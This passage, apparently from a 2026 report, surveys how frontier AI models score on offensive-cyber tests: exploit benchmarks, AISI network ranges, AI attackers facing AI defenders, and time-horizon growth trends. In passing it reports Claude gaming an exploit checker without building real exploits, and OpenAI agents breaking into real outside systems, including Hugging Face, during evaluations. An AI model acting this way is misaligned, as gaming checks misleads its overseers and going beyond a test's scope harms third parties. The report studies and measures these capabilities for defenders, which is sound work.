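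ExploitGym's success criterion also excludes some real break-ins. Mythos Preview captured the secret 226 times, but in 69 of those cases it did not use the intended flaw. Wang and colleagues are right to exclude these cases when measuring how well a model exploits a particular flaw. An attacker would be satisfied with any of them, though, and noticing an easier way in is a useful skill. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents took such shortcuts much too far when they broke into another company's systems during an ExploitGym run.

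Relying on an AI judge is a weakness, which is why Lee and Brumley avoided one. In Anthropic's runs, the judge is the same model that is being tested. The secret limits the errors this can cause, because the judge can reject a success but cannot turn a failure into one.

### Firefox 147

Anthropic's test on the Firefox browser shows most clearly how quickly exploit-building improved. It began with Claude Opus 4.6, which had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox for Mozilla, the browser's maker. *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model had about 350 chances to turn flaws like these into exploits, with various hints about where to look, and succeeded in two cases. Five other Claude models never succeeded. The researchers had to strengthen their checking software several times because Claude kept finding ways to satisfy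 it without a real exploit.

Anthropic then turned the experiment into a fixed test on Firefox 147. The model receives 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found and gets five attempts starting from each group, 250 in all. To succeed, it must read a secret file and copy it elsewhere, which JavaScript on a web page should never be able to do. Anthropic reported 181 working exploits for Mythos Preview in April. Mythos 5 later built 221, and Mythos 5.1 built 245, succeeding in 98% of its attempts. Claude Opus 5, a cheaper model from July 2026, built 131.

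The model can look through the available crashes and choose the most promising one, so a few good flaws may account for many of the successes. A 98% success rate therefore does not mean that 98% of the flaws were exploitable.

flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a hostile blog post about the April results, objects that "the Firefox test is not Firefox". The target is Firefox's JavaScript engine running by itself, without the browser's outer sandbox and several other protections. The post adds that Mythos Preview did not find the flaws and that Mozilla had already repaired them. All of this is true, and it rules out any claim that the model could take over an up-to-date Firefox by this route. It does not explain away the rise from two exploits to 245, because the engine lacked those protections from the start.

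### When the model has to find the flaw

Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test measures how well a model can both find and exploit flaws. OSS-Fuzz is a Google service that continually feeds unusual inputs to popular open-source programs to see what makes them crash. Anthropic's test uses about 830 of the service's entry points, the places where it feeds inputs to a program, from 228 projects. The model receives a fully patched program and one entry point, with no clue about where a flaw might be. It is scored on a five-level scale, from 0.2 for causing a crash to 1.0 for taking control of what the program does next.

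| Model | Released | Attempts in which it found a flaw | Attempts with the top grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 80.0% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 79.4% | 4 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 78.7% | 17 |

The three models are equally good at finding flaws and differ only in how well they can exploit them. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive cyber tasks, which may explain part of the difference. If so, a developer can release a model that is nearly as useful for finding bugs but much less useful for attacking. That would help defenders, although Opus 5 still earned 4 top grades.

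Even the best result is only about 2% of the entry points, which suggests that models cannot yet break every program on request. The figure was 98% on Firefox 147, where the model started with a supply of known crashes. Still, 2% of a large collection of software may be enough for an attacker who needs only one way in. According to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and reported that it was better at finding vulnerabilities.

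Models have done better at finding and exploiting flaws in smart contracts, small programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Cheng and colleagues tested Claude models on 12 contracts that thieves had robbed after the models' training data ended. Given eight attempts at each contract, Mythos Preview robbed all 12 in simulation and took the equivalent of $35 million. The next-best model took about $20 million. These contracts are much smaller than a browser, and the real thefts had already shown that each was vulnerable.

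### From a published fix to an exploit

Attackers often start from known flaws, so tests that use them can reflect real attacks. Xiao and colleagues measured how quickly Claude models could turn published fixes into exploits.

The researchers chose 18 repaired flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. The model received the source code change, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and the engine from before and after the repair. It had no internet access and no example input that triggered the flaw. Mythos Preview produced a crash for 14 of the 18, the first in about 12 minutes and 13 within 40 minutes. It then built working exploits for eight, the first in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8, a publicly available model that the researchers ran without safeguards, crashed the engine with 11 of the flaws but exploited only two.

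Mythos Preview was also more consistent than Opus 4.8. When Xiao and colleagues gave it 50 attempts at each of the 18 flaws, it caused the crash every time for seven of them, while Opus 4.8 did so for one.

The Windows experiment was harder because Microsoft does not publish the source code. The models had to work from the compiled programs, code reconstructed automatically from them, and Microsoft's short public notices. The 21 flaws were in the Windows kernel, and Microsoft had fixed them in January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended. The models started with an ordinary user's rights on a test machine and had to gain full control of it.

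Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 18 of the 21 flaws, all within six hours and at a total cost of about $2,200. It gained full control with eight. The slowest of the eight took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). The eight cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each, including failed attempts. No other model gained full control, though Opus 4.8 came close several times.

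Microsoft rates how likely human attackers are to exploit each flaw, which helps its customers decide what to fix first. It had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview caused crashes with 13 of those 14, and it gained full control through one that Microsoft had rated unlikely.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that one person can now turn a month's worth of patches into exploits in an afternoon. This overstates their results, since 13 of the 21 Windows flaws and 10 of the 18 Firefox flaws yielded no exploit. But an attacker does not need an exploit for every flaw. A well-run company may need a week or two to install a fix. That delay was fairly safe when most exploits took a month to build, but it no longer is if the first exploit can be ready on the day of the fix.

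The cost is also falling, and models outside their makers' control can now build exploits. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported N-day experiments in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built exploits for about $1,000 each. The flaws may not have been as hard to exploit as those in Anthropic's Windows experiment, so the lower price does not show that GLM 5.3 is more efficient. More importantly, nobody can withdraw GLM 5.3 or force its users to keep the safeguards on.

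Software makers can respond by shortening the delay, as Mozilla has done by moving Firefox's small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. More frequent updates will not help much with hospital equipment or factory controllers, whose owners can often install updates only at fixed times. Xiao and colleagues think the more lasting answer is to have fewer flaws to patch, for instance by rewriting critical components in programming languages that prevent most memory errors.

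### What lies outside these tests

An exploit in one of these tests is seldom enough to take over a protected computer.

| Test | What the model starts with | What it has to achieve | What an attacker would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | A description of the flaw | A crash or similar error | An exploit |
| ExploitBench | The flaw and its fix | Code execution in V8 | A way out of the browser's outer sandbox |
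| ExploitGym | An input that triggers the flaw | Code execution through that flaw | A way past any protections that were off |
| Firefox 147 | 50 groups of crashes | Copying a secret file | A way past the outer sandbox and other protections |
| OSS-Fuzz | An entry point, but no known flaw | Control of the program's next step | A complete exploit that works on a system in use |
| Firefox N-days | The fix | Reading a secret file | A way out of the outer sandbox |
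| Windows N-days | The fix and an ordinary user's account | Full control of the machine | A first foothold on the machine |

The outer sandbox matters most for the browser results. It surrounds the process that displays a web page and separates it from the user's files and the rest of the computer. V8 also has an internal sandbox, which protects one part of the engine's memory, and ExploitBench keeps it on. Cheng and colleagues compare arbitrary code execution in V8 to taking control of an entire browser tab. To get from the tab to the rest of the computer, an attacker usually needs at least one more vulnerability, and the exploits have to work together.

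OpenAI has tested GPT-6 Astra on that complete task. OpenAI reports that in expert-led assessments, the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. The user only had to open a file in the browser. Astra also used flaws it had found itself to go from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system. These results come closer to a break-in on a hardened target than any score from the automated tests. But they are individual successes, and they don't show how often the model would succeed on a browser or operating system that someone else chose. Astra's many failures on Irregular's FrontierCyber test suggest that such successes are still far from routine.

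None of the automated tests has a defender watching, and a model can crash the target any number of times. This matters less for building an exploit than for the rest of an intrusion, because an attacker can do the same on a private copy of the software. The target's owners see nothing until the attacker uses the finished exploit on them, and it may need to work only once.

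## Simulated network attacks

An exploit usually gives an attacker control of one machine at most. Cyber ranges test whether an AI agent can carry an attack through a whole simulated network. The leading models can now do this on small networks where nobody tries to stop them. A few experiments have added monitoring, automatic defences or a live opponent, with mixed results.

### How AISI's ranges work

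AISI describes its ranges in a statement in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5. It builds them from virtual machines and plants weaknesses common in real networks, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. The agent has to find these weaknesses and use them one after another until it reaches a fixed goal, such as copying certain data or disrupting equipment. The agent starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover choosing a target or getting in from outside.

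"The Last Ones" is AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the kind of network that runs physical machinery. It has only seven steps, but the agent has to get through ordinary office systems along the way.

AISI records how many steps each attempt completes and whether it reaches the end. The step count is useful because every model before Mythos Preview would have scored zero on a pass-or-fail measure. The tests run automatically, partly because AISI often has only a short time with a new model before its release, according to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk by an AISI staff member.

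On The Last Ones, the newest models get ten attempts each, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI stopped some older models, including GPT-4o, at 10 million. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached 100 million, so it would probably score higher with more tokens.

### From the first steps to a full takeover

Models from 2024 made little progress. GPT-4o levels off early in the attack on AISI's chart of steps completed, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, averaged 16 steps but never finished the attack.

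In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed an average of 22 steps and taken over the whole network in three of its ten attempts, which no model had done before. Those three attempts account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly better than Opus 4.6 usually did.

A few weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 achieved a full takeover in two of ten attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI published new results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview in May, and results for Mythos 5 in June.

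| Published | Model | Full takeovers of The Last Ones | Completions of Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | None | None |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | None |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | None |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5, later result | 3 of 10 | None |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, early versions | 6 of 10 | None |

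Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's true success rate. Three successes give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%, and six give one of about 26% to 88%, so the rise from three to six could be due to chance. But the newer version of Mythos Preview also finished Cooling Tower, where the earlier one had got stuck in the office systems, and this makes a real improvement more likely.

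Mythos 5 did as well as Mythos Preview on the corporate network but completed only two of Cooling Tower's seven steps. AISI draws no strong conclusion from this about the model's ability to attack industrial systems.

By July, both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over the corporate network, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026). "Consistently" seems generous if it means six successes in ten attempts. But an attacker whom nobody stops can try again, and a model with a 60% chance per attempt has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts.

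These results probably understate what the best models of late 2026 can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, says the model matches or exceeds Mythos 5 on the company's cyber tests. But the tests it reports measure exploit-building, and none uses a simulated network.

In a test that began in July 2026, AISI ran seven models on an existing range and a new one it had built, for a total of 122 runs. According to OpenAI, the agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. The test became known because some of the agents acted on real systems outside the range.

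### Why other tests give different rates

OpenAI also tests its models on simulated networks, but it counts a scenario as solved if the model succeeds in at least one of 16 attempts, so its success rates don't mean the same thing as AISI's. A model that takes over a network in 20% of its attempts has a 97% chance of being counted as solving the scenario, and one that succeeds in only 5% has a 56% chance. GPT-5.5's first result on The Last Ones, two successes in ten attempts, would almost certainly have counted as solving the scenario.

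Irregular, the security firm behind FrontierCyber, has another test called CyScenarioBench. Epoch AI lists it among independent tests that include AISI's ranges, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. According to Epoch, these tests together showed that leading models could find flaws and use them to get into realistic systems, before the July breach of the AI company Hugging Face.

*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), from the American defence contractor Booz Allen, is the widest comparison. It ranks 18 American and Chinese models by how well they find vulnerabilities in compiled software and how far they get through a corporate network. Each model attacked the network both with and without a stolen employee login. The scoring relied on traffic records, security logs and intrusion sensors, so a model could not earn points by falsely claiming success.

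With the stolen login, Claude Mythos gained administrator-level control of the network in every attempt, and Grok 4.5, Muse Spark 1.1 and the open-weight GLM-5.2 did so at least once. Only Claude Mythos gained that control without the login. Another four models got as far as lateral movement. About two thirds of the 18 models reliably gained a first foothold from outside without a login, a stage that AISI's ranges do not test.

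Booz Allen's headline index averages the scores for network attacks and finding vulnerabilities, so it is a poor guide to network attacks alone. Muse Spark 1.1 has the second-highest network score but comes fourth overall because it did badly at finding vulnerabilities.

GPT-5.6 Sol got only as far as lateral movement in Booz Allen's test, although it could consistently take over AISI's network. Safeguards may explain part of the difference. AISI tests models with safeguards off, whereas Booz Allen found that OpenAI's general model refused the task when told to stay hidden. A version tuned for security work accepted the same instructions.

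For its main ranking, Booz Allen had the models issue commands one at a time, without software to organize their work. Claude Sonnet performed about as well as Claude Mythos when the company gave it such software. The ranking therefore understates what many of the weaker models could do for an attacker who had built or downloaded similar software.

The networks probably also differ in difficulty. AISI considers GLM-5.2 about as capable as Opus 4.6, which never completed The Last Ones, yet GLM-5.2 gained full control of Booz Allen's simulated network. This suggests that Booz Allen's network was easier to complete, at least for an attacker who started with a login.

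Booz Allen calls its network "defended", but the sensors it describes were there to record and score the attack, and it mentions nobody who responded to what they recorded. The test resembles AISI's in this respect and adds little evidence about hardened targets.

### Basic protections without a response

AISI's range "Doing Life" is closer to a hardened network. It resembles The Last Ones, but every machine runs antivirus software, outdated communication protocols are disabled, and network traffic must carry cryptographic signatures to prevent tampering.

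As of June 2026, no model had completed Doing Life, according to the AISI statement that Anthropic published. The furthest any model had got was step 21 of 23. Mythos 5 reached that step more consistently than any other model, though Mythos Preview completed slightly more steps on average.

Basic protections made a difference, since the same models could finish the unprotected version more than half the time. But an intruder who stopped two steps short of the goal would still have completed most of the route, and might well have found something worth stealing.

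Doing Life still has a planted route to the goal, and no one acts on the suspicious activity its security software records. AISI therefore concludes only that models can follow a planted route through a small network with basic protections and no active response.

A success rate measured on an unmonitored range does not carry over to a monitored one, because even a modest chance of detection at each step considerably lowers the odds of completing a long attack. If each step of a 32-step attack independently has a 5% chance of raising an alarm that ends the attack, an attacker who makes no mistakes has a 0.95^32, or about 19%, chance of getting through all 32. With a 2% chance per step, it is about 52%. This calculation is simplified, since some steps are much noisier than others and a security team may ignore an alert.

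In April 2026, AISI said its future work would include ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Endpoint detection is security software that runs on each computer, and a hardened Tidewell would have it.

### What the alarms on AISI's own platform noticed

AISI has also tried models on a system that it had not designed as a test. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on a staging copy of the cloud platform that AISI's researchers use. The copy contained no real data, but its detection systems and defences were identical to the live platform's.

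The exercise assumed an attacker who already had an ordinary researcher's access. In one set-up, an agent worked alone and tried to read information that should be off limits to researchers. In the other, a security specialist directed the model and approved each action. Both attempts turned up the same configuration mistake, which AISI had not known about and has since fixed.

Exploiting that mistake took five steps in sequence and gave access to other users' work and data without any action by those users. One model found the route using less than £150 of tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but they thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

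This is stronger evidence than a range result in one respect, because nobody had planted the flaw. The owner was also an organization that knows a lot about security. But as with the ranges, the exercise began with access already gained.

One of AISI's alerting systems, a basic commercial product, did not flag any of the agents' activity. A more advanced system, which scans the cloud environment and has a small sensor on each machine, correctly flagged some of the more aggressive behaviour as abnormal. This included repeated attempts to take on other accounts' permissions and unexpected traffic leaving the staging environment.

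AISI does not report that any of these alerts stopped an agent. Unlike the basic system, the better one gave defenders a chance to respond, but whether they could have acted in time depends on who was watching and how quickly the agent moved.

### When the defences respond automatically

*Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) reports an experiment in which alerts did have consequences. Prinos and Brush set up a deliberately vulnerable network of eight machines, protected by Microsoft's commercial security product, Defender XDR. They attacked it with NodeZero, an automated tool for testing companies' security that their employer, Horizon3.ai, sells.

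In early trials, Microsoft's product suspended user accounts, disconnected machines and stopped NodeZero's attempts to steal passwords and move to other machines. Several attacks in a row achieved almost nothing.

The product reacted so strongly because alerts from previous runs had built up, which led it to rate the machines as high-risk. The researchers had to clear the alerts and reconnect the machines after every run. The first attack on a fresh network probably met much less resistance than the later ones.

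On AISI's ranges, by contrast, every attempt starts afresh, so a failure has no effect on the next one. Against a product that keeps a record of earlier alerts, a second or third attempt may be less likely to succeed than the first. The advantage that models get from many attempts could therefore shrink or disappear on a monitored network.

NodeZero is not one of the leading AI models, and a more capable attacker might adapt to the defences. Companies also do not always get this much protection from the products they buy. Prinos and Brush cite an assessment of 11 commercial products, most of which neither blocked nor recorded the majority of simulated attacks. They also cite a study in which security teams received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, only about 0.01% of which came from real attacks.

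Caution about disrupting normal work can weaken the defences further. Microsoft advises customers to run new protective rules for 30 days in a mode that records suspicious activity without blocking it. A company may therefore have all the right software while some of its rules don't yet block anything.

### AI attackers against AI defenders

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison of the same networks with and without a live defender. Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker in all the defended experiments. It received one opening instruction and no tactical advice, though an operator sometimes told it to continue when it paused. The defender was either another copy of Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that can run on an organization's own computers.

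| Network | Defender | Result without a defender | Result with a defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | Either model, controlling every machine | All 6 flags within an hour | No flags within an hour |
| 30 machines | Either model, controlling every machine | 20 of 30 flags within an hour | No flags within an hour |
| Company network | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 of 13 machines in about 4 hours | 6 of 13 machines in about 12 hours |
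| Company network | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 machines in about 4 hours | 11 of 13 machines in under 5 hours |
| Health provider and government agency | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 machines in about 48 hours, over several sessions | No machines in about 7 hours |
| Health provider and government agency | alias2-mini | 16 machines in about 48 hours, over several sessions | No machines in under 5 hours |

The results on the 6-machine and 30-machine networks overstate the defenders' success. On the 30-machine network, the defenders kept the attacker out by making every server unreachable. A real company could not do that for long without stopping its own business. The hour-long limit also gave the attacker little time to look for another way in.

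Partial protection was much less effective. When a single agent defended only one of the 30 machines, the attacker captured between 18 and 21 flags, compared with 20 when there was no defender. The attacker went through other machines with the same weakness.

On the company network, the Opus 4.6 defender slowed the attack but did not prevent it. It had 30 minutes to prepare, a full description of the network, and every administrator password. It changed all the staff passwords and blocked the attacker's address, but it left the factory passwords in place on the monitoring system, whose records contained the new staff passwords. The attacker found the new passwords there and then took control of the network.

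Neither side in that contest needed to exploit a software flaw. Without a defender, the attacker had got through the whole company network using default or reused passwords and the administrators' own tools. A model that is only moderately good at building exploits can therefore compromise a network that is fully up to date.

Eight more hours would help a security team that was ready to use them. The Opus 4.6 defender took about two hours to notice the attacker, while alias2-mini took about 20 minutes. But alias2-mini changed none of the staff passwords and locked itself out of its own computer four hours into the attack, and the attacker took over as many machines as it had with no defender.

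The attack on the last network, which combined a health provider with a government agency, failed against both defenders. Opus 4.6 detected the attack after 32 minutes and blocked it 16 minutes later. The attacker spent the remaining six hours trying to bypass the block, without success.

The fall from 16 machines to none nevertheless overstates what the defenders achieved, because the undefended attack had much more time. Its first session took over only three machines in about four hours, and its second took over eight in more than 11 hours. For a short attack, it is fairer to compare three machines with none.

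The alias2-mini result on this network is better evidence about ordinary security than about AI defenders. The defender put its blocking rules on the wrong computer and watched the wrong part of the network. The attacker still failed, mainly because the organizations already used strong passwords and limited repeated login attempts. But the same attacking model had got past those protections when it had several sessions and no opponent.

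Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues have commercial interests in the subject. Some work for Alias Robotics, which develops AI security agents, and others for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the company network and the health and government network. Each defender model had only one defended run on each of those two networks, so chance may also have affected who won.

They expect defended ranges to remain difficult as models improve, because the defenders will improve too. That seems plausible when the testers choose both the attacker and the defender, but a real attacker with a new model may face a company that has an older one, or no AI defender at all. Opus 4.6 was also a weaker attacker than the models that have since completed The Last Ones, so these experiments do not show how long the same defences would hold against Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

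A smaller test also found that stronger defence made attacks less successful. *ZERO-APT* (Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested an AI attacker on a Windows server while an AI defender read the server's logs. The attacker succeeded less often when the defender had clearer logs, and less often still when the defender also had information about the attacker's habits. Across all three levels of defence, the attacker still succeeded 79% of the time, but after every detection it was told what had given it away, which a real intruder would not be.

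Defenders can also mislead AI agents with false documents and messages, because an agent decides what to do next from the text it finds. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes a system called Cloak Honey Trap that plants such material to make an attacking agent follow false leads, waste tokens and report incorrect findings to its operator.

Booz Allen reports that its defenses against AI attackers, which include deception, reduced the attackers' success by more than 95%. The company sells security services and gives few details of the test, so the figure needs independent confirmation. Such decoys could still help a company that cannot fix every weakness quickly, because they can slow an intruder even after it gets in.

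## How fast the measured scores are rising

A single test stops showing how fast models are improving once they solve nearly all of its tasks, as happened with Cybench. To track progress over several years, researchers use a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a research non-profit, applied this measure to software engineering, and others have since applied it to hacking.

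### From human times to a time horizon

The researchers time security experts on each task, or ask experts to estimate the time if a full trial would be too expensive. Then they run a model on every task, usually several times, and record how often it succeeds. Most models solve nearly all the short tasks and few of the long ones, so the researchers can draw a curve that shows a model's chance of success at any task length.

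The curve comes from item response theory, a method that exam designers use to place candidates and questions on the same scale. Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, gives its simplest form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − β)))

Here θ is the model's ability, β is the task's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get harder. A time-horizon study uses the logarithm of the human time as the difficulty, so that going from 5 minutes to 10 counts as the same step as going from 4 hours to 8. If t is the human time for a task and H is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, the formula becomes:

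P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

The researchers choose the values of H and a that best fit the model's successes and failures. When t equals H, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so H is the 50% time horizon. The chance is 80% when a(log₂ H − log₂ t) equals the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. The 80% horizon is therefore H / 2^(1.39/a), which is always shorter than the 50% horizon.

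Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of one hour and a slope a of 0.6. It would solve 15-minute tasks 77% of the time and 4-hour tasks 23% of the time, and its 80% horizon would be about 12 minutes. With a slope of 1.2, its 80% horizon would be 27 minutes. A large gap between the two horizons means the model is unreliable even on tasks much shorter than its 50% horizon.

To estimate the pace, researchers plot the horizons of successive models against their release dates and fit an exponential curve:

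H(m) = H₀ × 2^(m/D)

H₀ is the horizon at the starting date, m is the number of months since then, and D is the doubling time. The curve is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and its slope gives D. AISI fits the line only to the most capable models of their time, and warns that the result is neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

Some errors that distort a single horizon don't affect the doubling time. If every human time in a study is twice what it should be, every horizon is also twice as long, but the doubling time stays the same. Errors that affect only the longest tasks distort the doubling time more, because the newest models' horizons depend mostly on those tasks.

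### The published doubling times

| Estimate | Tasks | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | Five sets of hacking tasks | 50% | About 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | AISI's own hacking tasks | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | AISI's own hacking tasks | 80% | 4.7 months since late 2024 |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 291 hacking tasks | 50% | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 since 2024 |
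| METR's results, as analysed by AISI in May 2026 | Software engineering | 80% | 4.2 months since late 2024 |

Peters tested models from the previous five years on tasks with estimated human times from half a second to 25 hours. The best models of June 2025 had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes. In an update that November, Peters listed several weaknesses in the work. Each model had only one attempt per task, the estimates of human times relied heavily on AI assistance, and all the data on longer tasks came from capture-the-flag competitions.

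A later study by Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit that grew out of Peters' work, addressed some of these problems. Peters describes the study in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* as an extension of METR's method, grounded in a study of ten professional security practitioners. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both from February 2026, had 50% horizons of about three hours when given two million tokens per task.

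Three hours is thirty times the six minutes that Peters had measured about eight months earlier. A five-month doubling time would only have tripled the horizon, so most of the difference probably comes from the new tasks, better human times and a different test set-up. The two studies found nearly the same recent pace but very different limits on how long a task a model can complete.

AISI's estimates come from a separate set of tasks that few people outside the institute have seen. It calculated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, counting from late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When AISI left out any single model, the newer estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But that estimate is based on a small number of models, and it is nearly half the one from three months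 earlier.

METR's early work on software engineering gave a doubling time of about seven months, according to Peters. When AISI analysed METR's results from late 2024 onward, it found a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4.0 with Mythos Preview included. Hacking and software engineering have therefore been advancing at a similar pace. This suggests that much of the progress in hacking comes from models getting better at long technical work in general, which would make it hard for a developer to improve either skill without the other.

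### A forecast that lasted less than a year

In AISI's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. An 8-hour task is 30 times as long, so reaching it would take 4.9 doublings (log₂ 30). That is 23 months if the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, or 39 months if it doubles every 8 months. Someone who extended these trends from Sonnet 4.5 would have expected a model with an 8-hour horizon in August 2027 or at the end of 2028.

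By May 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview had solved all six of AISI's tasks of 8 hours or more on every attempt, even under the cap of 2.5 million tokens. AISI reports that this model and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both of AISI's earlier trends.

Measured from Sonnet 4.5, the horizon doubled 4.9 times in eight months. This exaggerates how fast the best models improved because, according to AISI, Sonnet 4.5 was not among the strongest models for hacking when it came out.

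Six tasks is also a very small sample. A model that could solve 80% of all such tasks would have a 26% chance of solving all six if AISI had picked them at random. Repeating each task shows that the model can solve it reliably, but gives little evidence about other tasks of the same length. AISI acknowledges that a larger sample might include long tasks that are harder or easier for models.

The human times are uncertain too. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest, and only a few of the timings are for the six longest tasks. Some of the "8-hour" tasks might take another expert five or fifteen hours.

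Even an accurate figure for how long a task takes people is an imperfect measure of how hard it is for AI. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly and have little trouble with others that people find hard. For example, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, but an earlier version failed about a quarter of its attempts at expert-level tasks in AISI's April tests.

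AISI later estimated that the 80% horizon of the best models was roughly two hours under the 2.5-million-token cap. The estimate depends on all the tasks, so failures on shorter ones probably pull it down despite perfect scores on tasks of 8 hours or more. Going from 16 minutes to two hours takes 2.9 doublings, which is still about twice as many as a 4.7-month doubling time would give between Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview, though part of the excess comes from using Sonnet 4.5 as the starting point.

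The results show that the old trends underestimated the pace of improvement, and that AISI's tasks were no longer long enough to find the best models' limits. AISI cannot tell how quickly these models' reliability would fall on tasks longer than 12 hours, so its error bars for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 extend very far upward. It produced these error bars by recalculating each horizon 1,000 times from random resamples of its tasks and attempts.

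Solving an 8-hour puzzle doesn't show that a model can carry out an 8-hour intrusion. AISI left its simulated networks out of the calculation because it had only two at the time. On those networks, the version of Mythos Preview that solved every long puzzle failed in just over half of its attempts, even with forty times as many tokens.

### How the token budget changes the score and the trend

AISI kept the cap at 2.5 million tokens so it could compare old and new models, and so scores would stay low enough to measure.

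Working with Irregular, AISI found in March 2026 that success rates rise roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, another 25 points would require 1.25 billion tokens.

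Older models gained less from larger token budgets because they tended to lose track of what they had done, fail to recover from mistakes, or stop making progress. Models from November 2025 onward can make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as testers usually allow. Irregular saw the same pattern when it let its agents take up to 1,000 turns.

A token cap limits agents most on longer tasks. For 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI compared the time a person needs with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve the task. The tokens grew as a power of the human time, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. Because AISI counted only the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens on each task, the increase is not simply due to agents wasting tokens on longer tasks.

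AISI estimated that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' 80% horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. That sevenfold increase is 2.8 doublings, which would take 13 months of new models at the pace of one doubling every 4.7 months. The same budget increase raised one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

Lyptus found a similar effect when it gave a model more tokens. According to The Decoder, the length of task the model could complete at a 50% success rate rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. Such estimates therefore mean little unless the testers also state the token budget.

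The measured pace also depends on the token budget. For models released in the year before July 2026, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. That difference would shorten a 4.7-month doubling time to 2.9 months. Newer models benefit more from a large budget than older ones do, so a fixed low budget hides part of their improvement.

The two estimates are useful for different purposes. The low cap allows a fair comparison with models that could not use more tokens anyway. The higher budget is more relevant to what an attacker could do, because an attempt is cheap even at that budget. A defender who plans around the 2-hour horizon would underestimate such an attacker.

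Using more tokens per attempt is good value only up to a point. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. For example, a short attempt that costs $2 and succeeds once in 50 tries works out at $100 per success, while a longer one that costs $10 and succeeds once in four tries works out at $40. Eventually the cost per success rises again, because the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI saw the cost per success fall and then rise on its harder tasks.

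Irregular's attempts cost less than $1 on average for the easier challenges and up to $20 for most of the harder ones, with a few approaching $100. These figures are for single tasks, so they do not show what a whole intrusion would cost.

Although average scores have risen steadily, newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test, according to AISI. A new model with a longer time horizon may therefore still be worse at some parts of an attack.

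### A jump or a faster trend

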